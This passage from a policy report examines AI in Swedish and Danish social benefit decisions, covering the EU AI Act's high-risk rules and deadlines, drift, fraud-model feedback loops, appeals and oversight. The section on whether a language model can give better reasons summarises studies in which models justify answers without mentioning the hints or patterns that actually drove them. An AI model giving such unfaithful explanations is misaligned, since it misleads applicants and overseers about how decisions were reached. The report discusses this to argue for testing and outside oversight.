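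Calling a system decision support makes less difference under the EU AI Act than it did in Swedish municipal law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on public benefits. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose (Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* summarises this part). The Commission's examples of systems whose purpose puts them outside the category include software that only recommends which official should assess an application.

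A tool that only transcribes Anna's meeting is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that suggests whether her reason was acceptable probably is. A tool that drafts a summary of the meeting is somewhere in between. If a municipality sets up a general chatbot to assess applications, the Act can treat the municipality as the provider, with all the duties of a company that builds such a system.

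Fraud selection is harder to classify, since it evaluates whether someone deserves a closer look. Amnesty thinks Udbetaling Danmark's models are at least high-risk and that the ban on social scoring should apply to them. The ban has been in force since February 2025, so if it applies, the authority can't wait for the later deadlines.

Those deadlines have moved. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them:

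| System used for benefit decisions | When the high-risk requirements apply |
|---|---|
| New type of AI system, first in use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Type already in use before that date and not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |
| Type already in use but significantly redesigned later | From the redesign |
| Robot that falls outside the definition of AI | Never |

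Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general, but the extra time comes from an article about systems already in use. That article applies to the type of system rather than each copy. If a supplier sells a model to one municipality in November 2027, others can start using the same unchanged model in 2028 and still have until 2030. The rule also gives authorities a reason to keep a flawed old model as it is, since a thorough redesign would make the requirements apply sooner.

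Once the requirements apply, providers must manage risks, check their training data and keep technical documentation. A public authority must assess how the system would affect fundamental rights before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. Someone harmed by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties would address many of the complaints about Trelleborg's robot, but they probably will not apply to it.

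### Drift after launch

Drift is likely to be a bigger problem with learned models. When the Swedish rules change on 1 January 2027, a developer can replace the old norm in a robot, though someone has to remember to do it. A model trained on past decisions can't learn what counts as "exceptional reasons", because no municipality has made a decision under that test. By the time there are enough decisions to learn from, caseworkers will have developed their own habits, and the model will learn those too.

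A language model has an advantage here because staff can give it the new law on the day it takes effect. They would still have to check that it applies the new legal test rather than the old one, which appears in far more of its training data. They would also have to repeat the check whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update could change its answers even if the law and the municipality's instructions stayed the same.

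Fraud models can also create drift by influencing the data that later models learn from. In the example of the two groups of parents, each group had made 2,000 mistakes, but the investigations found 30 in the first and 10 in the second. An agency that trained its next model only on the mistakes it had found would conclude that three quarters of them came from the first group. The new model would select even more people from that group, and the records would seem to confirm its choices. Random checks prevent this because they keep showing how common mistakes really are.

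### Could a language model give better reasons?

There is a good case that AI could treat people more individually than fixed rules do. A language model could read Maria's explanation that her sister sent the money for a bed, prompt her for more detail, and flag to the caseworker that counting the money as income would leave the family worse off than before. It could do this in Arabic, whereas Trelleborg's form requires applicants to write in Swedish. It could also pick up a mention of her daughter's problems at school, if the form had room for one. Most criticism of robots concerns what they can't take into account, and a language model can take in much more.

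But taking in more information does not settle how much weight to give it. The law leaves that judgment to the municipality, and a model could answer the question about the bed the same way every time and still be wrong.

A model's explanation may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions and justified those answers without mentioning the pattern. On questions about social groups, they justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotypes. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning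 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models a municipality would buy today. The tests also used exam-style questions rather than social assistance applications. Still, they show that a fluent and relevant explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Suppose a model refuses Anna's application and gives as its reason that she had no acceptable excuse for not applying for jobs, but it would have approved the same application under a different surname. Her decision letter could meet every formal requirement for giving reasons without mentioning that her surname affected the outcome.

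Refusal letters written by caseworkers have the same weakness, since a caseworker's gender or opinions may affect a decision without appearing in the letter. A model is easier to test for such hidden influences, because staff can submit the same application a thousand times with different surnames, which would be impractical with a caseworker.

Ordinary calculations would be safer if fixed rules produced the amount and printed the rule and figures, and the language model only put them into plain language or translated them. Anna's letter would then give the real reason for the decision, and staff or another program could check that it contains the right figures.

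### Appeals

An ordinary Swedish appeal would protect Anna about as well against a learned model as against a robot. The court makes its own calculation, so she could win even if the explanation for the decision was misleading.

With a learned model, appeals would do less for people who did not appeal. When a robot has applied one wrong rule, a municipality can correct every affected case at once, but a faulty learned model may have no single wrong rule to find. The municipality could run an improved model on all the old applications, but some amounts would go up and others down. A difference between two models does not prove that the first was obviously wrong, so Sweden's duty to correct obvious errors would be much harder to apply.

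People whom a fraud model selects for investigation are even worse off, because they usually cannot appeal the selection. According to Amnesty, Danish law does not require the authority to tell them that an algorithm led to the investigation. They can appeal if they lose the benefit, but a parent who goes two months without the money and then receives it has no decision to appeal.

### Oversight

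Some old methods of oversight are less useful for learned models. Reading the code reveals less, and a lawyer can't approve a model's rules before launch if nobody has written them. Staff can still test a model on invented applications, but they need many more of them and must rerun the tests after each update.

Comparing outcomes matters more. Lighthouse Reports found large differences between groups without seeing the Swedish model's code, and ISF had done much the same in 2018. Such comparisons require random checks and some data on the groups. Udbetaling Danmark replied that it held no such data. Getting it poses a dilemma, because collecting information on people's ethnicity or health carries its own risks. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act eases this dilemma by letting authorities that use AI process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

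The Swedish case also shows that finding a problem with a model may not be enough to stop its use. Försäkringskassan used its model until the summer of 2025, although ISF had criticised the model in 2018 and Försäkringskassan's own data protection officer had questioned its legality in 2020. The Danish cuts were easier to act on because everyone could agree that cutting a payment without a decision was unlawful. With a learned model, the authority can dispute the measure of fairness, as Försäkringskassan did, and then write a test that its model passes. Someone outside the authority should therefore choose the test, preferably before the model has selected anyone.
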